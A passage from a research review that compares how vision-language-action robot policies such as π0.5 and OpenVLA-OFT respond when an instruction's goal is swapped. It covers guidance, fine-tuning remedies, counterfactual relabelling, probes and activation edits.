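For π0.5, training-free guidance raised contact with the new target by 9.7 percentage points and completion of the new task by 3.6. The weights did not change, so π0.5 was already capable of pursuing some goals that it did not pursue without guidance. But completion of the original task fell by 17.4 points. Many of the runs that no longer completed the original task did not complete the new one either, because π0.5 lacked the skill or because amplifying the goal signal disrupted the movement.

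OpenVLA-OFT barely changed, even with ω twice as high. Its results in these scenes are close to the second row of the invented example. That doesn't show it lacks the skill, since it completed 14.4% of the CF-Spatial tasks once the original object was gone.

π0 lost as much of its old behaviour as π0.5 and gained nothing. On CF-Object, its completion of the original task fell from 45.0% to 15.0% while completion of the new one rose only from 0.0% to 0.6%. One plausible reason is the habit that Zhang and colleagues found in π0, which reaches for the place where the requested item stood in training. Amplifying that instruction would send the arm to the wrong place more firmly.

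On CF-Object, training-free guidance made X-VLA complete the original task more often (56.6% of runs, up from 50.2%), and its contact with the new target fell from 1.4% to zero. We would expect this if guidance mostly amplified the effect of having any instruction at all, which is to start the robot working, while the robot still picked the object based on the scene.

The separate vision-only model usually redirects the robot better, probably because it estimates a_without more accurately. A VLA that has always had an instruction may behave oddly with an empty one, whereas the vision-only model has learned to predict actions from the scene alone. However, it is less reliable as a diagnosis because the two actions now come from two networks. Suppose a goal-blind VLA moves −4 cm for every instruction and the vision-only model moves −4.5 cm. With ω = 3, the guided movement is −3 cm. The behaviour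 has changed although the instruction had no effect, and an arm pushed off its usual path may touch other objects by accident.

This could explain some of OpenVLA-OFT's results. With the separate model, its completion rate on the original task dropped from 78.6% to 41.0%, but it completed only 2.1% of the new tasks. A tester could check this by keeping the guidance on and asking for different objects in turn. If the robot's choice doesn't change with the request, the guidance has only disrupted the robot's behavior.

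A third approach made performance worse. Developers of image generators usually train one model with the text randomly removed from some examples, so that it can make predictions both with and without text. When Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 this way, its contact with new targets on CF-Spatial fell from 39.3% to 9.5%, and it completed the original task in 86.5% of runs. They attribute this to weaker language conditioning. Removing the instruction while still requiring the same movement trains a policy to produce that movement without relying on the instruction.

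Researchers can also amplify the goal signal inside the network. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenWAM, a world-action model. The researchers isolated the part of its representation of an object that changes when the instruction names that object, and strengthened it. On a set of picking tasks from LIBERO-CF, contact with the requested object rose from 7.0% to 80.0% and success from 3.8% to 53.0%, without further training. OpenWAM could evidently already make these movements. However, the researchers helped it find the requested object by strengthening the signal at that object's position in the image, so the result is better evidence of unused skill than of understanding.

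It also limits what we can infer from OpenVLA-OFT. A policy may have a usable goal signal in its middle layers that later layers override. The two final actions would then be almost equal, and amplifying their difference would do little.

### Contrasting the new goal with the old one

Many of these failures begin when developers fine-tune a general policy on a few demonstrations of one task. Huang, Shao and colleagues call the result lock-in and try to prevent it (*Breaking Lock-In*, 2026). They fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations of a single task, such as putting the mug on the left plate, then changed one element of the instruction.

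Their method, DeLock, adds a penalty λ‖θ_v − θ_v^pre‖² to the loss during fine-tuning, where θ_v are the weights of the vision encoder (the part that processes images) and θ_v^pre are their values before fine-tuning. The penalty discourages the encoder from drifting from what it learned in pretraining. At test time, DeLock uses a guidance formula like the one above, but contrasts the new instruction with the trained one instead of an empty one. It applies this contrast at each step as π0.5 turns random noise into a movement.

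This contrast is better for a swap test. Both inputs are complete sentences, so the effects of having a sentence at all largely cancel, leaving the effect of changing the goal.

The table totals the results of seven swapped tasks with 20 trials each. Three tasks change a colour or an object, and four change a position. In one of the position tasks, the robot must also choose a door by the picture on it. RETAIN is an existing method that averages the weights of the fine-tuned and pretrained policies.

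| Version | Colour and object swaps | Position swaps |
|---|---|---|
| DeLock | 55 of 60 | 51 of 80 |
| DeLock without the contrast | 50 of 60 | 0 of 80 |
| DeLock without the penalty | 18 of 60 | 0 of 80 |
| DeLock with a frozen vision encoder | 43 of 60 | 25 of 80 |
| RETAIN | 9 of 60 | 3 of 80 |

In the position swaps, changing only the decoding raised the policy's successes from 0 to 51. With that change, the policy could open the upper microwave and tell the left cup from the right one in most runs. An ordinary swap test would have shown no successes on those four tasks, and a tester might well have concluded that the policy could do neither.

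Without the penalty, the same contrast recovered nothing. Ordinary fine-tuning had apparently removed the goal signal or made it too weak to amplify. All versions still did well on the trained instructions, so the loss didn't show up in those scores.

Huang and colleagues tested a simpler explanation for the position results: with only two plates, pushing the robot away from the left one will often send it to the right one, whatever the new instruction is. They asked for the mug on the "write" plate, and the robot put it on the left plate, as in training, so the contrast does not simply push the robot away from its old goal. This was a single demonstration with one misspelling, and it would be worth repeating with other instructions.

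More data alone did not solve the problem. A version of π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID, a large robot dataset, succeeded in 36 of 40 trials on the two real-robot colour and object swaps. But it took the correct cup in 11 of 20 trials when asked for the left one and 8 of 20 when asked for the right one, which is about chance.

### Teaching the new goal

Retraining on the swapped goal is the obvious remedy, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Hou and Zhao fine-tuned π0.5 on several mixtures of original LIBERO tasks and alternative tasks from LangGap.

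| Training tasks | Alternatives tested | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alternative | 1 | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 alternatives and 1 original | 5 | 0% | 28% |
| The same 5 alternatives and all 40 originals | 5 | 0% | 4% |
| 16 alternatives | 16 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| The same 16 alternatives and all 40 originals | 16 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The 90% in the first row comes from nine successes in ten runs. The demonstrations could have taught the policy both the movement and the meaning of the instruction, so this result does not show that the earlier policy could already do the task.

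It also doesn't show that the new policy follows instructions. All the fine-tuning data for that run came with one instruction, so a policy could fit it perfectly while ignoring the instruction. Hou and Zhao themselves attribute the 90% to memorisation. A tester could check by giving the retrained policy the original instruction in the same scene. If it still carries out the alternative task, fine-tuning has changed which task it performs by default without making it follow instructions.

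Success fell to 28% with six tasks, and a lack of training on each task doesn't explain the drop. The runs used batches of eight examples, for 20,000 steps with one task and 200,000 with six. If the program sampled all tasks equally, the six-task run included about 267,000 training examples per task, compared with 160,000 in the single-task run. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but learning to choose between goals seems to have been harder than learning a single goal.

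Less practice on each task may explain the next drop, from 28% to 4%. Spreading the same 200,000 steps over 45 tasks leaves about 36,000 examples for each, which Hou and Zhao call dilution. A run with more steps, or one that sampled the alternatives more often, would show whether the original tasks also interfere in some other way.

The gains hardly extended to other goals. On all 59 alternatives, most of which were not in the training data, the 45-task policy scored 22.8% and the policy trained on 56 tasks scored 20.4%, compared with 21.4% for the unmodified π0.5. Success on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 89.5% for the 45-task policy and 85.5% for the 56-task policy.

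Ji and colleagues got better results from similar training. They fine-tuned OpenWAM on simulated scenes in which the same starting image leads to different movements under different instructions. Its success rate in held-out scenes rose from 11.05% to 47.76%. Their data came from many more scenes than Hou and Zhao's, which may be why more of the learning carried over to new scenes.

### New labels for old recordings

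Recording a demonstration for every alternative takes a lot of work, and it may be impossible for an old dataset whose scenes can't be recreated. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead generates the alternatives from existing recordings of mobile robots.

Suppose a robot drove straight down a hallway. A vision-language model is given the images and proposes something else the robot could have done, such as following the left wall. It also picks the matching simple command from a list of six, including "turn left", "adjust left" and "stop". A small policy, trained earlier to obey those commands, then produces the movement. The training set now contains the same image with two instructions, each paired with its own movement.

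The aim is to increase I(a; ℓ | o), which measures how much the instruction reveals about the action given the image. Glossop and colleagues prove that this is at least H(ℓᵃ | o) − H(ℓᵃ | ℓ, o), where ℓᵃ is the simple command. The first term grows as the same image is paired with more varied commands, and the second shrinks as the full instruction makes the command clearer. If three commands are equally likely for an image and the instruction always identifies the right one, the bound is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the image determines the command, the bound is zero.

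The evaluation compared five systems on 27 instructions in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park, with 645 trials. The standard VLA used the same recordings and architecture, but its instructions described only what the robot had actually done. The planner used a vision-language model to choose simple commands during the run. CoNVOI, an earlier system with a laser scanner, ran on fewer tasks.

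| System | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| VLA with counterfactual labels | 68 of 135 |
| Smaller network with counterfactual labels | 44 of 135 |
| CoNVOI | 40 of 105 |
| Planner | 26 of 135 |
| Standard VLA | 23 of 135 |

These counts put the VLA with counterfactual labels 33 points ahead of the standard VLA, although the paper's text gives the gain as 27.

The standard VLA is a good control because only the labels differ. But the total doesn't measure how well the policy with counterfactual labels handles swaps. Four pairs of instructions differ only in left and right, such as "move to the left of the chair" and "move to the right of the chair". The new policy succeeded in 19 of these 40 trials, and a policy that ignored direction could have succeeded in 20 by always choosing the same side. In the pair about a pillar, the new policy succeeded in 2 of 10 trials and the standard VLA in all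 10. The new policy's advantage is clearer with named objects. Indoors, it reached the right one in 21 of 30 trials, compared with 5 of 30 for the standard VLA.

Ji and colleagues went further and trained OpenWAM without demonstrating any new movements. They paired recorded images with alternative instructions and trained the policy to mark which part of the image contained the requested object, while it learned actions only from the original demonstrations. Success on LIBERO-CF rose from 5.1% to 65.1%, and contact with the new target rose from 14.4% to 90.3%. Since the policy was never shown how to move for the new goals, it must have failed before mainly because it didn't link the instruction to the object.

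A policy that has memorised one movement for each instruction needs demonstrations in which the instruction stays the same and the scene changes. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports that adding such demonstrations, and training on matched pairs together, raised π0.5's success from 36% to 59% when objects had swapped places. On a real arm, success at new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40 with the same number of demonstrations. But the robot must be able to see which movement applies. When the researchers mirrored LIBERO-Object scenes from front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

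### Which remedies add skill

Guidance doesn't teach the policy new skills, because it doesn't change the weights. Fang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, and *Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos* (2026) makes the same point about steering in general. DeLock's penalty changes what the policy learns, but it preserves abilities from pretraining and contains no information about the new goal. Ji and colleagues' object labels teach the policy what an instruction refers to, but not how to move. CAST has nearly the same limitation, because its new movements come from a policy trained on the same recordings. Of the remedies tested here, only new demonstrations can supply a movement that the robot has never learned.

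Demonstrations can also teach a policy the meaning of a goal it did not understand, so an improvement after retraining does not identify its cause. Fang and colleagues ran a small experiment that helps separate the possible causes. They fine-tuned π0.5 on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of the usual task in each scene and zero, one or two of each alternative task, then tested it with and without guidance from a vision-only model. The table cells show successes in ten trials, first without guidance and then with it.

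| Demonstrations of each alternative | Take left cup | Take right cup | Put cup on plate | Put cup in basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 8 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 7 | 2 / 6 |
| 2 | 4 / 8 | 2 / 5 | 8 / 9 | 8 / 8 |

With no demonstrations of the plate task, guidance raised success from three trials to eight, so π0.5 could already put the cup on the plate but mostly didn't. Guidance didn't help with the basket task until the robot had seen one demonstration, which may have taught it the movement, the meaning of the request, or both. The left cup is identical to the middle one, which the robot had practised lifting, so in that task it probably lacked the meaning of "left".

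## What the network represents when the goal is swapped

When a robot takes the middle cup after a request for the left one, the word "left" may have had no effect on its network, or it may have had an effect that something else outweighed. The swap test gives the same result in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers can look for traces of the new goal in the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, or change the activations and see whether the robot acts differently.

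### Signs that the instruction has an effect

Jiang and colleagues tested whether their four policies respond to language at all by replacing the instruction with a random sentence. Each cell gives the percentage success rate on the original task, first with the original instruction and then with a random sentence.

| Policy | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
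| π0.5 | 98.8 / 66.4 | 98.2 / 64.9 | 98.0 / 11.7 | 92.4 / 78.6 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.7 / 53.2 | 98.5 / 52.8 | 97.5 / 4.0 | 94.4 / 59.6 |
| FastWAM | 98.2 / 37.4 | 100.0 / 87.0 | 97.0 / 4.8 | 95.2 / 47.6 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 / 75.2 | 99.6 / 49.2 | 97.2 / 12.0 | 98.5 / 79.8 |

Success fell in every suite, so none of these policies ignores the goal completely. But on LIBERO-Object, a random sentence disrupted the original task more than a request for another item on the table did. GR00T N1.7 completed the original task in 52.8% of runs with a random sentence and 90.9% with a request for another item, and LingBot-VA did so in 49.2% and 84.4%. This fits the earlier suggestion that a familiar sentence gets the robot to act, while the scene determines which item it picks.

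Jiang and colleagues then checked whether a new target changes the movement the network is preparing. These policies start from random noise and refine it into a movement over several steps, with many layers in each step. The researchers applied the policy's final readout to the intermediate layers to get a provisional movement â at each layer. They took one successful run per model and, at every point where the policy planned its next movements, recalculated the plan with a different instruction. They kept the images, the robot's position and the noise the same, and the robot never carried out the new plans. They measured the average squared difference from the plan under the original instruction, ‖â_new − â_original‖² / d, where d is the number of values in the plan.

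In all four models, naming an object that wasn't in the scene changed the plan least, naming another item on the table changed it more, and a random sentence changed it most. So the new target affected the planned movement, but the measure doesn't record the direction of the change. A robot that reached for the ketchup a little more slowly would score above zero, even if it came no closer to choosing the milk. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had measured how far each plan shifted towards the new item.

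### Reading the new goal with a probe

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on the activations of a frozen network. It computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. If a probe correctly predicts whether someone asked the robot for milk or ketchup, the activations contain that information in a form that weighted sums can extract.

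Jiang and colleagues trained probes on 60 combinations of scene and instruction, made from the ten LIBERO-Object scenes with six requested items each. They tested the probes on combinations left out of training. The probes identified the requested item with near-ceiling accuracy in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, whereas guessing among the ten possible items would be right about 10% of the time. They did equally well on 36 combinations from real scenes. The researchers also compared the policies before and after fine-tuning and found that it had not erased the item's identity.

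Even with these controls, the probes may only be detecting the item's name in the instruction. Their input is the average activation over the instruction's words, and the instructions differed only in that name. A probe trained on the words themselves, without the network, could also have scored 100%. Testing on new combinations does little to rule this out, because each sentence appears with six different scenes and was usually in the probe's training data. So the probes don't show that the network has linked the word "milk" to the carton on the table.

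A second set of probes identified the scene from the same activations, also with near-ceiling accuracy. This is more informative, because the wording alone can't identify the scene, so information from the image must have reached the part of the network that processes the instruction. Jiang and colleagues also separated π0.5's activations into 12 components. After fine-tuning, all 12 depended more on the scene and less on the requested item in every layer they analysed from the second onward. This fits the idea that fine-tuning taught the policy to associate scenes with tasks, although the researchers don't claim that it causes the failures. Their attention measurements suggest that the instruction contributes less to these policies' actions than the images or the robot's own position.

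Ji and colleagues trained a more demanding probe on the activations for small patches of the image. For each patch that shows an object, the probe predicts whether that object is the requested one. The same patch can be correct under one instruction and wrong under another, so a probe that relied only on the object's appearance would score 50%. They tested the probe on 515 instructions in 256 scenes and averaged its accuracy over all the layers and network positions they examined. The average was 51.5% for the original OpenWAM, which mostly fails to follow new instructions, and 77.5% for the version they had trained on different instructions in the same scenes.

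A claim that a policy has "encoded" the new goal can therefore mean that its activations for the instruction contain the name of the requested item, or that its activations for the image mark which object that is. The name may be easy to find even when the object is barely marked. The average of 51.5% suggests that the link between word and object was weak in most of the network, though a few layers may have had a stronger signal.

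Probing experiments also need a baseline. *Searching for Goals* describes an agent with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. Probes predicted the agent's likely goals accurately from its activations, but probes that used only the game's raw observations were about as accurate. The best next goal is often obvious from the state of the game, so a probe can predict it whether or not the agent has computed it. Adding the directions found by the probes to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals.

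### Why a policy can encode a goal and not act on it

A probe can detect information anywhere in the activations, but the next layer may use only some of it. Suppose a network's state contains a number x for the usual target in the scene and a number y for the object named in the instruction, each −1 for the bowl and +1 for the mug. The robot goes for the mug if ax + by is positive and for the bowl if it is negative. In the kitchen, x = −1, and a request for the mug sets y = +1.

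In a network with a = 5 and b = 0, the sum is −5, and in a second network with a = 5 and b = 1, it is −4, so the robot takes the bowl in both cases. A probe can decode y perfectly from both networks, and the swap test gives the same result for both. But in the second network the instruction affects the sum, although the scene outweighs it. Making y six times larger raises that network's sum to +1 and sends the robot to the mug, while no change to y would affect the sum in the first network.

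Ji and colleagues propose that failed swaps work like the second network. In their account, the activations for an object contain a part v that depends on its appearance. The usual target also carries a signal P, and the object named in the instruction carries a signal I. In the kitchen this gives:

| Instruction | Activation at the mug | Activation at the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| "mug" | v_mug + I | v_bowl + P |
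| "bowl" | v_mug | v_bowl + P + I |

To isolate I, the researchers can subtract the bowl's activation from the mug's in each row, subtract the second result from the first, and halve the difference. Everything else cancels. They can't isolate P this way because it is always attached to the bowl.

Amplifying I at the requested object, the edit described earlier, let OpenWAM complete about half of the picking tasks without further training. In a second experiment, the researchers moved the signal associated with the usual target to the requested object, and the policy succeeded in 50.8% of runs. This second result is weaker evidence about language because the researchers chose where to put the signal, so the same edit could redirect a policy that ignored its instruction. The result does suggest that the policy's bias toward the usual target is strong enough to determine what the robot does.

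The first experiment is evidence that an instruction can influence the network but too weakly to govern what the robot does, which a behavioural swap can't detect. In the runs that amplification rescued, OpenWAM hadn't ignored the new goal, since the signal that the researchers amplified came from the instruction. It wasn't incompetent either, since it could carry out the task. Ji and colleagues' training with object labels seems to work by strengthening the existing signal. After training, I was larger and pointed in nearly the same direction, while P had changed only modestly.

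Information that is easy to read from a policy's activations is not always useful for controlling the robot. Grant and colleagues found 20 of the 1,024 dimensions in a late layer of π0.5 that distinguish four tasks. For five pairs of tasks, they replaced the values of those 20 dimensions during one task with values from the other. The robot still completed its assigned task in every run for three pairs and in 67% of runs for a fourth. Replacing all 1,024 values made it fail completely in four of the five pairs. These results are only weak evidence that the policy doesn't use the 20 dimensions, because replacing 15 dimensions linked to movement also did little harm. Changing any 2% of the layer might have too small an effect to matter.

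*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports some success at steering OpenVLA-OFT towards or away from a chosen mug, but states that finding a representation that suits both probing and steering is an open problem.

A small change in the activations can also have a large effect on the action. Wulff also tested the edited instructions described earlier by restoring the original instruction's activations at selected layers and measuring how much closer the predicted movement came to the demonstrated one. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction word had one of the largest effects of any edit, even though it changed the overall pattern of activations comparatively little. A tester therefore can't judge how much an instruction matters from how much it changes the activations.

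### Replacing one task's activations with another's

Grant and colleagues used a more drastic method, which they call activation injection. π0.5 has a vision-language model, which processes the images and the instruction, and an 18-layer "action expert", which produces the movements. The procedure for π0.5 is as follows:

1. Run task A successfully and save the activations at every step.
2. Start task B in its own scene.
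3. At each step of task B, overwrite the output of layers 16 and 17 of the action expert with the activations saved from the same step of task A.
4. Let the network finish its calculation, and carry out the resulting action.
5. Compare the robot's actions with those from ordinary runs of both tasks.

The comparison uses the cosine between two actions, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. At step t, let a_t be the action after the replacement, and let a_t^A and a_t^B be the actions from ordinary runs of the two tasks. Then

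Δ_t = cos(a_t, a_t^A) − cos(a_t, a_t^B),

and the override rate is the probability that Δ_t > 0.05, given that |Δ_t| > 0.05. It excludes near-ties. For π0.5 the rate was 99.6% over 1,968 episodes, and the robot completed task B in only 2.6% of them. The formula counts individual steps, although the paper also describes the 99.6% as a share of episodes.

An override rate of 99.6% means that the actions nearly always resembled task A's more than task B's, not that the robot reproduced task A exactly. In a smaller test of the same replacement, the actions had an average cosine of 0.55 with task A's and 0.15 with task B's, whereas ordinary runs of task B had a cosine of 0.90 with each other. The measure is also not very sensitive to timing. When the researchers shuffled the saved steps into a random order, the override rate was still 87.0%.

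A control experiment replaced the activations with random ones of the same overall size. The actions were closer to task A's in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would give. Disrupting the network is therefore not enough to produce task A's movements, and the content of the saved activations matters.

The researchers repeated the experiment on a real UR10e robot arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. With the stacking activations inserted, the arm switched to stacking in 26 of 26 runs. With the soft-toy activations inserted, it switched to the toy task in 18 of 26 runs, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. It never switched in 49 runs with no activations replaced, and it switched once in 48 runs with random activations. The researchers then moved the object used in the recorded task 10 to 15 cm from its position during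 the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position, where it closed on empty air or picked up a different block if one was there.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores "motor programs" tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The experiment is poor evidence for that because they replaced activations in layers 16 and 17, the last two in the action expert, whose output almost completely determines the movement. They report that when they also reused the saved run's random noise, the resulting action matched the saved one exactly. Inserting these activations is therefore close to playing back a recording of the arm's commands, which would also send the arm to the old position. When the researchers gave the arm the same task as an ordinary instruction, with no replacement, it reached for the object in its new place.

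The override results also vary a lot between architectures, partly because of the method. The table shows percentages. In the column that includes ties, the figures for X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 come from comparing the gripper's velocity instead of the action.

| Policy | Override, ties excluded | Override, ties included | Completes task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
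| X-VLA | 99.8 | 52.8 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

X-VLA's 99.8% excludes the 60% of its steps that were ties. Grant and colleagues suggest that SmolVLA's lower figure could reflect its design, but its software also let them replace only part of each layer's output, so more information about the current scene could still remain. No policy completed task B in more than 5% of runs, which shows how easily a replacement can break a policy without redirecting it.

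The inserted activations also differ greatly from those the network normally produces in the new scene. Grant and colleagues used a standard measure of distance from typical activations and found an average distance of 46.9 for inserted activations at layer 16, compared with 18.0 for natural ones. Only 0.4% of the inserted activations fell within the range that covers 95% of natural ones. The random activations were at least as unusual and didn't produce task A, so being unusual isn't enough to explain the override. But a network's response to a state it never reaches on its own may reveal little about how it normally chooses a goal.

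### Restoring a goal without an instruction

Another experiment in the same study avoids the playback problem by editing activations earlier in the network, where it processes the instruction. Grant and colleagues started with the meaningless filler instructions and, at the positions of the instruction's words, added the average difference in activations between the true instruction and the filler. The later layers still had to compute a movement from the current images.

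The table gives success rates in percent. As controls, the researchers added either a random signal of the same size or the signal for a different task. They tested SmolVLA on LIBERO-Object and the other models on LIBERO-Goal.

| Policy | True instruction | Filler | Filler + task signal | Filler + random signal | Filler + another task's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93 | 8 | 75 | 4 | 1 |
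| SmolVLA | 92 | 0 | 52 | 0 | 1 |
| X-VLA | 96 | 2 | 56 | 3 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 91 | 3 | 93 | 10 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 20 | 27 | 20 | 0 |

The edit restored the choice of goal in four of the five architectures, and the controls didn't. In π0.5, adding a single direction in an early layer was enough. Edits at two later layers had failed in a pilot, which suggests that π0.5 uses its instruction early. SmolVLA needed a different signal for each word position, and in X-VLA the edit had to cover the image positions as well. The edit had little effect in OpenVLA-OFT, the only one of the five that processes images, instructions and actions in a single stack of layers without a separate language pathway. A failed edit therefore doesn't show that a policy has no goal signal, since the signal may take another form.

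This is better evidence than the override rate that an internal goal signal controls a policy's behaviour. It is not yet an internal goal swap, because the filler contains no request and the added signal therefore had no competing instruction to overcome. The researchers also computed each signal from runs in the same scene, on tasks the policy could already do. A test closer to the failed swaps would add the signal for "milk" in a LIBERO-Object scene whose usual target is the ketchup, then check which item the robot picks up.

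### Redirecting an agent that has no goal input

Researchers can also try to redirect an agent that never receives a goal as input. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner.

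The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the cheese. Each is a 16 by 16 grid of activations, roughly a map of the maze, with high values near the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from a different maze and looked at the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese.

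Mini and colleagues then set one of the 32,768 activations in that layer to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is much closer to a goal swap than replacing the final layers of π0.5, because the agent still had to find its own way through the maze. It also differs from the failed Craftax experiment, where intervening on the directions that predicted the agent's goals did not change those goals.

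However, the edits gave only partial control over the agent. It sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The edits were less effective for targets further from the route to the top-right corner, where training had taught the agent to go. Wentworth's proposal to retarget a system's search would need a target that researchers can set freely, and they have not found one even in this small agent, which has 3.5 million parameters.
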